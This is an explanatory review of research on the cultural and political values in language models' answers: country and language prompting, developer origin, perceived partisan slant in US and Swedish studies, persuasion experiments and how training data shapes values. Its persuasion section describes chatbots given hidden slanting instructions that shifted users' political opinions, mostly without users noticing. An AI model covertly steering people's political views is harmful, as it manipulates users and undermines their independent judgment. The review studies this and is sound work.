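Naming a country in the prompt usually brings a model's answers closer to that country's values. When Tao and colleagues told models to answer as someone born and living in a given country, the answers moved closer for 71% to 81% of countries, depending on the model. GPT-4o's average distance fell from 2.42 to 1.57. Its distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but its distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43 because its default answers were already close to Finland's and the instruction moved them away.

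Newer models place countries more accurately on the map. When Daryani and colleagues named the country, the average distance fell to between 0.15 for Gemini and 0.24 for Qwen. Qwen, GPT and, more weakly, Claude still leaned towards self-expression, but Gemini did not. The models placed Iran most accurately, at 0.09, and Thailand least accurately, at 0.40. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were also among the five worst. Most of these places have plenty of online text, so a shortage of it can't fully explain the errors.

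These results show that the models can roughly predict how people in each country answer surveys, but not that a model changes its own answers for a user from that country. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) tested the two separately in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*. They put 101 World Values Survey questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B for 13 country-language pairs, including Egypt in Arabic, India in Hindi and Mexico in Spanish.

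The researchers asked each question in four ways. The first used the local language and mentioned no country. The second added a statement such as "I am from Jordan". The third told the model to answer as if it were from Jordan, and the fourth asked how someone from Jordan would answer. For each version, the researchers measured the gap between the model's answer and the spread of human answers, shown here on a scale from 0 to 100, and compared it with the gap for the plain English question. Positive numbers in the table mean the prompt brought the model closer to the human answers.

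| Model | Gap with plain English question | Local language only | User's country stated | Model answers as a local | Model predicts a local's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 34 | −0.5 | 0.7 | 3.1 | 7.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31 | −1.0 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37 | 1.2 | 3.8 | 5.9 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 32 | −3.4 | −0.7 | 2.0 | 3.4 |

Naming the country usually helped a little. Even when GPT-5.4 and Gemini were asked to predict a local person's answer, they closed only about a fifth of the gap, and Gemini gave no usable answer to 21% of those questions. The second prompt had little effect on any model except Gemini. It is the closest to ordinary use, since people may mention where they live but rarely ask a chatbot to answer as someone else from their country.

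Part of the gap was impossible to close, because each model gave one answer per question and one answer can't match a divided public. If 62% of a country's people say yes and 38% say no, the best single answer, yes, is still 38 points away from the public's split.

The improvement depended heavily on the country. When the models predicted a local's answers, three of the four improved most for Jordan, and there were also large gains for Egypt, India, China, Kenya and Colombia. GPT-5.4 gained only 1.0 point for Great Britain, 1.8 for Canada and 2.5 for the United States, and Qwen got worse for all three. Wedgwood and colleagues think that models handle large, well-known contrasts between countries better than fine distinctions among similar ones.

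Results also varied by subject. All four models improved most clearly on religion and did much worse on democracy and trust in institutions. GPT-5.4 predicted far more trust in India than Indians reported, and failed to predict the unusually high trust reported in China. This may help explain why the models look so good on the Inglehart-Welzel map. Several of the map's ten questions concern religion and traditional morality, and none concerns trust in courts, parliaments or the press.

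### Asking in another language

Many users never mention their country but do write in their own language. Durmus and colleagues found in 2023 that translating the questions didn't necessarily make the answers most similar to those of the language's speakers, and the table shows the same for newer models. When the local language was the only cue, the answers of three of the four models became slightly less similar to those of its speakers.

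The language of the prompt still changes what models write. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write roughly 74,000 passages in response to prompts in 16 languages on 14 topics, including immigration, gender and climate change. For each combination of model, language and topic, they requested ten passages in favour, ten against and ten neutral. They trained a small classifier to tell the model's own favourable passages from its critical ones, then used it to score where the neutral passages fell between the two. A score near the middle means a passage resembles neither side more than the other.

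Leaving aside differences between differently worded prompts, language accounted for 62% of the variation in these neutral points, topic for 26% and the choice of model for 12%. A user who switches from English to Thai may therefore see a bigger change than one who switches from one company's chatbot to another's. The models also shifted in similar ways. The average of ten models predicted the pattern of the eleventh with a correlation of 0.61.

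No language was more conservative than the others on every topic, and the same language could give relatively favourable answers on one topic and relatively critical ones on another. Amayuelas and colleagues found that these differences matched known differences in cultural values no better than chance, so language shifts the answers, but apparently not towards the speakers' own culture.

The wording of individual prompts accounted for 88% of the variation, so the percentages above divide up only the remaining 12%. The researchers also used only one translation of each phrase, so some of the language effect could come from the translator's choice of words. Swapping near-synonyms such as "about" and "regarding" within a language moved the neutral point by 0.163 units, compared with 0.284 for changing the language and 0.085 for changing the model.

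In a narrower case, the language effect did resemble one found in earlier research on people. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* reports that models judged the same description of depression to be more severe in English than in Chinese, and were more likely to recommend a therapist. A bilingual user who asks for advice about a depressed friend could therefore get different advice in each language.

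### Where the developer is based

If Western companies build Western values into their models, Chinese companies' models should be closer to China. The evidence on this is split.

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, had models describe many politically relevant people in the six official UN languages and analysed how favourable the descriptions were. Favourability towards the same people varied between models from different regions, and between languages within a single model. "Western" and "Chinese" are rough categories even for developers, because American models also differed among themselves on progressive values, and Chinese models meant for the international market differed from those meant for the domestic one.

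Two other comparisons found a difference in the expected direction. In *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models* (Kan, He and colleagues, 2026), Western models ranked individualistic values such as autonomy first, while Chinese models favoured relational values such as harmony. *AI models as cultural beings* (Tan, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT with the Chinese chatbot ErnieBot and also found distinct cultural outlooks.

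Comparisons with survey answers give the opposite result. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) tested an American, a Polish and a Chinese model on groups of people from the three countries, and no model matched its home country best. The Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, did worse on China than any model did on any other country. Qwen3-4B is very small, so its failure might reflect weak ability more than foreign values. But Qwen3.6-Plus, a far more capable model from the same developer, leaned most strongly towards self-expression of the four models that Daryani and colleagues tested.

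These results could all be right, because the studies measured different things. A Chinese developer has strong legal and commercial reasons to control what its model writes about political leaders and dissidents. It has much less reason to adjust answers about petitions, happiness or what children should learn, so those answers may still reflect the training text. If so, a model's answers could resemble those of its developer's country on politics and those of Protestant Europe on private life. No one has yet tested the same models on both kinds of question in enough languages to confirm this.

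### Disagreement within a country

A country's point on the map is a national average, so it hides disagreement within the country. If 80% of a country's adults support the death penalty, a model that adapts to the user's nationality will lean towards keeping it, which doesn't match the views of one user in five. Those users may find a foreign model's answer closer to their own view than a "culturally aligned" one.

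Models are often worst at matching the views of people who are least present online. *Implicit bias in digital health* found that models reproduced the health attitudes of internet users and of people with more education and income more accurately than those of others. A model could therefore seem to represent a poor country well while mostly reflecting the views of its urban graduates.

Retraining a model to match some groups better can also change which groups it matches worst. Czolgowski and Iyasele divided people in the United States, Poland and China into 63 groups by country, sex, age and education, and retrained the Polish model on the five groups it matched worst. This reduced its measured bias by 16.8%. The worst-matched groups were older Americans before the retraining and older Chinese people afterwards.

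When Durmus and colleagues asked their model to consider a particular country's perspective, its answers moved closer to that country's opinions but could reflect harmful stereotypes. Survey scores don't detect these stereotypes, because a model scores well by choosing a country's most common answer, whatever reason it gives.

The values that models attribute to a country may also be out of date. Daryani and colleagues compared the models' positions with each country's earlier surveys. On average, the survey that matched best was older than the most recent one by from 4.5 years (Gemini) to 7 years (Claude). In ten countries, including Germany, Brazil and Turkey, values had moved steadily in one direction, and the models typically reproduced only 45% to 68% of that movement. Stating the survey year in the prompt made almost no difference. People in a fast-changing country may therefore get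 answers that reflect the values people there held several years ago.

Some developers and researchers go beyond prompts and train models on a country's survey answers. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) examined how this affects the variety of the models' answers. They trained six small models on the answers of 20 people from each of 14 countries. They then described other real respondents to the models, such as a female teacher in China, and had the models answer as those people.

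Training brought every model's answers closer to those of real respondents, by about 2 to 12 points out of 100, but it also made the answers much more alike across countries. Diversity, measured as the average difference between answers for people from different countries, was 37.9 for real people, between 17.5 and 31.2 for the untrained models, and below 11 for every trained model. One version of Google's Gemma 2 scored 0.5, so it gave almost everyone the same answers, even though its match with real people had improved by about 2 points.

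This loss of variety, which Zhang, Xu and Zhang call cultural flattening, can raise a model's score. If 60% of a group would answer yes to a question and 40% no, a model that always answers yes matches a randomly chosen member 60% of the time. A model that reproduces the real division, answering yes at random in 60% of cases, matches only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Training that rewards matches with individuals therefore pushes a model towards the majority's answer unless the description lets it predict who belongs to the minority.

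The trained models behaved this way. They chose the most common human answer more often than people did, and on a typical question their answers covered little more than one option, compared with 3.6 for people. Their answers could therefore show almost no disagreement within a country, let alone between countries. The models had only 4 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones might keep more variety. Still, the result shows that a model can score higher on cultural alignment by leaving out minority views.

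### Effects on people's writing

Survey answers matter less if the values they reflect don't carry over into ordinary use. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) tested this with 118 people from India and the United States, who did writing tasks that drew on their own culture, some with suggestions from an AI model and some without.

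With the model's suggestions, Indian participants wrote in a more Western style, which changed both what they wrote about and how they expressed themselves. The paper illustrates this with the answer "Sylvester Stallone" to a question about the writer's favourite celebrity. The researchers compared writing with and without suggestions, so they could attribute the change to the model rather than to existing differences between Indian and American writers.

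The experiment was small, used a model from 2024 and measured what people wrote, not whether their values changed. Suggestions that appear while someone is typing may also have more influence than a chatbot's reply, which the user has to copy or rewrite. The Indian participants saved less effort by using the suggestions than the Americans did, and their writing moved further from its usual style.

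## Which political positions the answers favour, and whether they move users

Within a single country, most arguments about chatbots' values are about left and right. A quiz or classifier can place a model's answers on that scale, but its designer has to decide in advance which answers count as left-wing. The American political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall let ordinary readers decide instead.

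### What American readers see

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. They showed pairs of answers, without the models' names, to 10,007 Americans, who judged whether the answers were slanted and in which direction. The researchers averaged the 180,126 judgements into a score for each model.

Readers, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as left-leaning. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, readers saw a left-leaning slant in nearly all the models' answers. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in models from all eight companies and Democrats in models from seven, though the average slant for Google and DeepSeek was too small to distinguish from neutral. Readers saw the strongest slant in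 OpenAI's models, four times as strong as in Google's, and the second strongest in models from Elon Musk's company xAI.

Democrats also saw a slant, and their judgements are the most informative part of the result. If only Republicans had seen one, the result might have shown more about Republicans than about the models.

One question was whether the United States should keep or abolish the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that abolition promotes fairness and shows that every life has value. It didn't mention victims' families or deterrence, and readers judged the answer left-leaning. In Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall writes that readers judged an answer from Gemini neutral and one from Amazon's Nova fairly right-leaning. The question therefore didn't force a left-leaning answer.

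Hall also describes a second round, which covered models released by late summer 2025. Grok had the strongest left-leaning score, and Gemini was the only major model without a noticeable one. Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in three of the five major models.

Readers can mistake an accurate answer for a partisan one, so perceived slant doesn't prove that an answer is unfair. The researchers reply that their questions mostly depend on values that facts can't settle, and that Democrats, Republicans and independents all saw slant on many topics. This is a good reply for questions about the death penalty or school vouchers, but it would be weaker for a question about whether vaccines work. Hall accepts that an answer can seem neutral and still be wrong.

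When the researchers then instructed the models to take a neutral stance, the answers contained more words such as "balance", "complex" and "sides". One of Google's models gave strong arguments for and against the death penalty and noted that the states remain divided. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), the instruction significantly reduced the slant readers saw, particularly among Republicans. Republicans also became modestly more interested in using the models.

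Readers from both parties, and independents, gave their highest quality ratings to answers without a slant. Partisans preferred a slant towards their own side to one towards the other, but they rated unslanted answers well above both. These ratings alone can't show that balance caused the approval, since people may call an answer unslanted because they like it. The neutrality instruction is better evidence, because it changed only how the model answered, and readers thought the resulting answers were better. But people who rate balanced answers highly in a survey might still choose a chatbot that agrees with them.

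Hall reports that language models' ratings of political bias often differ from those of American readers. So he distrusts the tests in which Anthropic and OpenAI used their own models to grade their models' answers.

### Answers of thirty words

In June 2026 the Washington Post repeated the questions with newer models (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). It sent the questions through the companies' APIs, without personalisation, and limited each answer to 30 words. A reporter read each answer and noted whether it contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. The Post then asked every question five more times and had another model classify the answers. Its labels matched the reporter's in 98% of cases, and the share of answers in each category stayed fairly stable.

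The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 offered only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning ones in a single answer. DeepSeek V4 Pro offered only left-leaning arguments in 70% of its answers, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 7%. The rest of Claude's answers (57%) and Gemini's (93%) gave both sides.

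GPT-5.5 endorsed abolishing the Electoral College, taxing the wealthy more and adopting single-payer health care. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek both argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades. Even Arya, a model that the right-wing social network Gab advertises as conservative, gave only left-leaning arguments in half its answers. Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but 40% of its answers contained only left-leaning arguments, and fewer contained only right-leaning ones.

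OpenAI said it couldn't replicate the findings, and Google couldn't reproduce Gemini's few one-sided answers. Anthropic objected that the test doesn't reflect how most people use Claude, whose answers normally have more room for context. The objection is partly right. In 30 words a model can either give a verdict with a reason or fit in two very short arguments, so a model that would otherwise write four balanced paragraphs may have to drop one side. But Gemini nearly always kept both sides under the same limit. The test therefore shows which arguments a model keeps when space is short, and it probably overstates the slant in full-length replies.

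The scoring has weaknesses too. An answer that mentions both sides can still favour one through emphasis, so Gemini's 93% doesn't show that its answers were neutral. The Decoder adds that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights, so a one-sided answer might be right. One question asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources, and only Gemini offered an argument in favour.

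### Six models and eight Swedish parties

In the weeks before Sweden's parliamentary election on 13 September 2026, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues had six models write texts in Swedish about 107 policy proposals (*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, 2026). They took 97 of the proposals from popular websites that match voters with parties and added ten of their own. The proposals included a meat tax, leaving the EU and lowering the age of criminal responsibility.

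The method comes from IssueBench, a writing test by Röttger and colleagues. The Swedish team translated 77 of its templates and combined them with neutral, positive and negative versions of the proposals, which gave 24,717 prompts per model and 148,302 in all. About 1% of the replies were blank.

Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the texts into IssueBench's five categories, which the researchers scored from +2 (wholly in favour of the proposal) through 0 (balanced) to −2 (wholly against). On whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, Grok wrote 11 texts wholly in favour, 1 mostly in favour, 25 balanced, 17 mostly against and 20 wholly against, and refused three times. Leaving out the refusals, its position was:

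(2 × 11 + 1 − 17 − 2 × 20) / 74 = −0.46

The party-matching websites place each party on the same scale, but without the zero. The Social Democrats, the largest party, were at −2 on this proposal, 1.54 points from Grok. The Greens were at +2, 2.46 points away. The researchers averaged these distances over the 97 proposals for which they had party positions.

The Social Democrats were the closest party to all six models, but none of the differences in distance between parties remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Bruinsma says it isn't possible to conclude that the models support any party.

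Grok differed most from the others in which proposals it favoured. It scored +1.22 on requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, while the other five averaged −0.03. It also gave more support to banning burqas in public (+1.36 against +0.54) and to prison sentences for children (+1.40 against +0.63).

### How both findings can be right

The Post's test covered five of the six developers in the Swedish study. Both studies included Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but they used different versions of the other three developers' models.

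| Developer | US questions: answers with only left-leaning arguments | Swedish proposals: number, out of 107, on which at least half the texts were balanced | Closest Swedish party (distance) | Furthest Swedish party (distance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 80% | 77 | Social Democrats and Centre Party (1.52) | Left Party (1.78) |
| DeepSeek | 70% | 11 | Social Democrats (1.45) | Christian Democrats (1.82) |
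| Anthropic | 43% | 31 | Social Democrats (1.48) | Christian Democrats (1.79) |
| xAI | 40% | 9 | Social Democrats and Moderates (1.49) | Left Party (1.92) |
| Google | 7% | 43 | Social Democrats (1.49) | Christian Democrats (1.79) |

OpenAI's model was the most one-sided in the American test and the most balanced in the Swedish study. Much of the difference is probably due to the task. The Post asked a direct question and allowed 30 words, while the Swedish team asked for an essay or a post and allowed several hundred, which leaves room to present a second side. Language and model version may also have contributed.

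The two countries also have different political centres. Single-payer health care is a left-wing demand in the United States, while in Sweden taxes already pay for most health care and the parties argue about who should run it. No party in the Swedish parliament campaigns to bring back the death penalty, so a model's answer against it conflicts with the view of most Americans but not with the position of any Swedish party. Bruinsma and colleagues describe Sweden as further to the left than the United States on matters such as tax and welfare.

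The American results with IssueBench support this explanation, because the method was similar to the Swedish one. On a scale from −1 to +1, the models were on average about 0.3 from Democratic voters and about 0.8 from Republican voters. Long writing tasks can therefore reveal a clear lean when models are compared with voters of the two American parties. On ten of the 20 issues, the models' stance was more extreme than that of either party's voters. But those models date from 2024, and newer ones may write more balanced texts.

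The Swedish finding of "no favoured party" also doesn't rule out a modest lean, which could easily go undetected. A model that wrote only balanced texts would score 0 on every proposal. Every party is 1 or 2 points from zero on every proposal, so this model's average distance from each party would be between 1 and 2. The real distances, from 1.45 to 1.92, all fall in that range, so they show only that no model's texts follow a party's programme closely.

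The models also tended to agree with whatever was proposed. When the prompt asked for neither side, no model wrote mostly against any of the 107 proposals. The paper's example of a neutral prompt asks for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which invites agreement. Apart from Grok, the models averaged +0.83 for introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 for repealing the Gender Recognition Act, although these proposals point in opposite political directions. A model that favours left-wing and right-wing proposals alike will score near the political middle. Grok opposed a third legal gender and scored +1.92 on repeal, so it was more consistent than the other models on this subject.

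The researchers also hadn't finished checking the automatic sorting by hand. This matters less than it would in a study of perceived slant, because telling arguments for a proposal from arguments against it is much simpler. They tested single prompts with no chat history, whereas regular users often have a long one.

Tests disagree about which way Grok leans. American readers scored it as the most left-leaning major model in late summer 2025. In May 2026 the evaluation company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. According to News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), Grok's biased answers mostly leaned right, while those from the other three leaned left. A month later the Post found that Grok gave more left-leaning answers than right-leaning ones.

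Part of the explanation may be that xAI has changed the model. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that only Grok had changed notably. The choice of topics also matters. In the Post's test, Grok leaned left on many subjects but took a purely right-leaning position on transgender rights. About a quarter of the Swedish party-matching proposals concern migration and crime, so that study gave more weight to subjects on which Grok is conservative.

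### Strong leans that cancel out

An average can therefore hide most of what a user would notice. Suppose a model's answers strongly favour both abolishing the death penalty and deporting more migrants. Their average position may be centrist, but a user who asks about only one of these subjects gets a one-sided answer.

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues found this pattern in 31 models (*Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent*, 2025). They had the models vote on 495 bills from the US Congress, decide 59 Supreme Court cases and answer 46 questions from a survey of 60,000 Americans. They placed models and people on the same scales, using methods political scientists developed for legislators and judges.

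The models' overall position depended heavily on whom they were compared with and on which political dimension. On the main dimension that divides Congress, they fell between the two parties. On a second dimension, which political scientists usually associate with civil rights and social justice, the middle-ranking model was more liberal than 86% of Democrats in Congress. Compared with ordinary voters, most models were close to those who call themselves strong Democrats.

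The researchers also used the survey to compare positions on eight separate subjects. GPT-4o was close to strong Democrats, or more liberal than they were, on nearly all of them. Mistral Nemo was strongly liberal on health care, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on gun control and the police. Grok's most conservative position was on climate, and DeepSeek's was on government spending.

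To measure this mixture, the researchers scored each conservative answer +1 and each liberal answer −1 and calculated the variance, which is 0 if all the answers are on one side and 1 if they are evenly divided. The median voter's variance was about 0.8, equivalent to roughly 72% of answers on one side and 28% on the other. For strong partisans it was 0.6, or about 82% and 18%. Most models were close to the strong partisans, but two gave more mixed answers than the median voter.

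The format probably exaggerates how extreme the models are. Each model had to answer as a voter with a single word, such as "support" or "oppose", so its average could be central only if its answers offset each other. Several of the models were also very small. But the Swedish texts show a similar pattern without a forced choice. On average, Grok was equally far from the Social Democrats and the right-wing Moderates, to two decimal places, even though it took strongly conservative positions on several migration and gender proposals.

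A single left-right score therefore poorly predicts what a particular user will read. Sakhawat and colleagues reached the same conclusion from political quizzes and recommended measuring several dimensions separately.

### Whether slanted answers change opinions

The clearest way to test whether a chatbot's slant changes what people think is to assign people at random to chatbots with different slants. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats and gave each one of three versions of GPT-3.5. Hidden instructions made one version liberal and another conservative, and the third was a neutral control. The participants knew they would talk to an AI model but not that it might be biased.

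In the first task, participants gave their opinions on two little-known subjects before and after talking to the model. One was a subject conservatives usually support, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. The other was a subject liberals usually support, such as the Lacey Act, a wildlife protection law from 1900. Most participants began by asking what the subject was, much as they might use a search engine.

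The biased models shifted people's views, including those of people from the opposing party. On the liberal subjects, both Democrats and Republicans had about four times the odds of a larger shift in the conservative direction if they talked to the conservative model rather than the neutral one. On the conservative subjects, the liberal model reduced support in both parties, while the conservative model raised it significantly only among Democrats, possibly because Republicans already agreed.

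The liberal model had no extra effect on the liberal subjects, because the neutral model had already moved both parties in a liberal direction. When people know little about a subject, even a chatbot that wasn't told to slant its answers can change their opinions.

In the second task, participants acted as a mayor dividing money among four services, then discussed their plan with the model. Democrats who talked to the conservative model cut education by 5.7 percentage points of the budget on average and welfare by 2.7, and gave 5.5 more to veterans and 3.0 more to public safety. Republicans who talked to the liberal model took 6.6 points from public safety and gave 5.0 more to education and 3.4 more to welfare.

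The researchers found no significant difference in persuasion techniques between the three versions, but the versions stressed different aspects of the budget. For example, the conservative model wrote more about safety and security, and the liberal model wrote more about equality. The Algorithms+Elections Project inferred a similar shift in emphasis from ChatGPT's election answers.

Only 54% of the people who used a biased model recognised the bias, and they were swayed about as much as those who didn't. People who said they knew more than average about AI seemed slightly less affected, though the evidence is weak.

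These results show what a slanted chatbot can do, but they are weaker evidence about the chatbots people normally use. The hidden instructions produced a much stronger slant than most default answers have, the topics were obscure, the model is long obsolete, and each combination of party and model had only about 50 people.

Aldahoul and colleagues came closer to ordinary use by choosing models that already leaned strongly one way on a subject. They asked 1,500 Americans four policy questions each and randomly assigned them a chatbot for some of the questions. With the chatbot, participants were 5 percentage points more likely to give an answer matching the model's lean. The effect was 7 points on immigration and 8 on the police. Participants asked for information in two thirds of their messages and for the chatbot's opinion in only 3.5%. The chatbot shifted the answers of people who followed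 politics closely as much as those of people who didn't.

Some of the shift might come from having any information to read, whatever its slant, because participants had to spend at least three minutes with the chatbot but typically answered the other questions in about 16 seconds. An encyclopedia article of similar length would have been a better control.

Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) used such a control in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*. They had 1,912 Americans read about two events, the 1919 Seattle general strike and the 1968 student protests that led to ethnic studies departments at universities. Each person read either Wikipedia's summaries or GPT-4o's, which were written in its default manner, with a liberal framing or with a conservative one. All four versions were factually accurate. Participants then gave their opinions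 on related questions, such as when strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Summary | Average opinion afterwards | Difference from Wikipedia | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | +0.21 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

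Cohen's d is the difference divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's opinions vary. A value of 0.14 is small. A randomly chosen person from the default group would have a more liberal opinion than one from the Wikipedia group about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the summaries made no difference. Shu and colleagues describe the change as a move from a moderate stance towards a somewhat liberal one, but this overstates a change of a tenth of a point that happens to cross 3.5.

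The default summary, for which nobody had requested a slant, had an effect half as large as that of the deliberately liberal text and about as large as that of the deliberately conservative one. The liberal text moved liberals, moderates and conservatives by similar amounts, while the conservative text had a clear effect only on conservatives. The default summary's effect was significant when the researchers pooled all readers, but not in any of the three groups separately.

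The experiment covered only one model, GPT-4o from 2024, and two events, both of them protests or strikes. In further tests, GPT-4o also framed a range of similar events liberally, even without the instruction to write as a historian and teacher. GPT-4o's summaries led to more liberal opinions than Wikipedia's did, but Wikipedia isn't a neutral baseline, and this difference would also appear if its summaries were slightly conservative.

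Researchers disagree about whether such small effects add up. AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, a press release about the experiment, says the effects are modest but could compound for someone who often asks chatbots for facts. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) argues that most people will still consume little political news even with widespread AI use, and that changing public opinion durably and at scale will remain difficult. The experiments can't settle this because they measured opinions straight after a single session, and finding out would require following the same users for months. A shift of a tenth of a point could disappear within a week, as the effects of political advertising often do, or it could grow as a student asks more questions over several years.

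## How training puts values into a model

The leans described so far are found in finished models, and they could have entered at any stage of training. To find out which stage, researchers need the training data or checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The companies behind the leading chatbots rarely release either, so nearly all the evidence comes from open models that are smaller and simpler than the ones most people use.

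### What the training text contains

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined between 145,000 and 474,000 documents from each of six datasets used to train three open models. All three models learned mostly from English text, and the researchers excluded code, mathematics and documents in other languages. They used language models to label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

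| Dataset (model) | Stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile (Pythia) | Pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon 2) | Pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| Dolma 3 (OLMo 3) | Pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Dolmino 3 (OLMo 3) | Late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| Sample conversations (OLMo 3) | Post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
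| Compared answers (OLMo 3) | Post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

About one in twenty pretraining documents leaned left or right, and left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset. The post-training data contained less political content, but the imbalance was much greater. The true imbalance may be larger, because the labelling models missed 41% of left-leaning articles in a test set but only 25% of right-leaning ones.

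Left-leaning documents also dealt more often with minority rights, renewable energy and affordable housing, and right-leaning ones with taxation, Christianity and gun laws. A model may therefore learn a fuller case for the left on some subjects and for the right on others, which would fit the mixed leanings that Aldahoul and colleagues found.

Ceron and colleagues then compared the documents' positions on eight policy issues with the models' answers to 239 statements from European voting-advice websites. The correlation was high, averaging 0.88. But the pretraining datasets' positions correlated with one another at 0.96, so a model would have matched a dataset it wasn't trained on almost as well. The result therefore can't show that a particular dataset caused a particular model's views.

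### Changing the text and measuring the shift

An experiment that changes only the training text can show whether the text causes a change in a model's values. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early example. The researchers continued the pretraining of RoBERTa and GPT-2, two small models from before ChatGPT, separately on six collections of text. Each collection was left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning and came from either news sites or Reddit. The collections were about the same size, and the researchers had filtered out hate speech.

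They then placed each model on the Political Compass, where both scales run from −10 to 10. RoBERTa fills in missing words, so they gave it each statement followed by "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "oppose". Left-leaning text generally moved the models left, and right-leaning text moved them right. The largest shift came from left-leaning Reddit posts, which moved RoBERTa from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social scale. Most shifts were far smaller. News changed RoBERTa less than Reddit did, by an average of 0.64 points on the social scale compared with 1.60.

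Later work showed that the quiz is a weak measure, but its wording stayed the same, so wording can't easily explain a six-point shift. The experiment probably exaggerates the effect any one source has in normal training, because the partisan text came last and wasn't mixed with other text.

Removing a source has less predictable effects. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 models that differed only in their pretraining data. It measured social stereotypes by checking which of two sentences a model gave a higher probability, for example that Italy is full of "lazy" or of "diligent" people. Removing Reddit brought the gender scores closer to neutral on both tests, but it moved the race scores in opposite directions on the two.

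Yahia and colleagues also followed models through training, using more than 780 checkpoints. In OLMo 2 1B, the preference for stereotypes rose most steeply in the first 7% of pretraining, as the model was learning basic language skills, and then stayed roughly level through post-training. The preference tended to be stronger when the stereotyped words appeared together more often in the training text. Models apparently learn stereotypes by the same process that teaches them which words go together. The study didn't test whether they learn political positions as early.

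### Learning from sample conversations

In *Value Drifts* (2025), Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues tracked four pretrained models through both steps of post-training, first on sample replies and then on people's preferences between answers. At each checkpoint they asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration, and used GPT-4o to classify the replies as supporting, opposing or neutral.

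Most of the change came from the sample replies, and it happened quickly. When the researchers trained a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, the model's probability of replying neutrally on immigration rose by 38 percentage points. Nearly all of that rise came in the first tenth of training. When they trained the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks and replies, it became no more neutral, and its support for immigration rose by 15 points.

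The WildChat replies came from GPT-3.5, which often didn't take sides. A developer who trains on another company's replies can therefore copy that company's approach to politics without choosing one.

Preference tuning usually changed the model's values less. Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets tend to express nearly the same values, so the model learns little about values from comparing them. When they built a dataset in which the two answers clearly differed, tuning changed the model's positions. Even with a standard dataset, though, one method raised support on climate questions by 27 points.

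### Who the raters are and what they are told

InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, learned from the choices of 40 contractors whom OpenAI hired through Upwork and Scale AI, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024). OpenAI gave them written instructions to judge answers by how helpful, truthful and harmless they were, and revised those instructions during the project. OpenAI's paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), shows the rating form, which included a score from 1 to 7 for each answer.

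Such instructions leave a lot to the rater's judgment. For example, a prosecutor and a prison chaplain may disagree about whether an essay defending executions is harmful.

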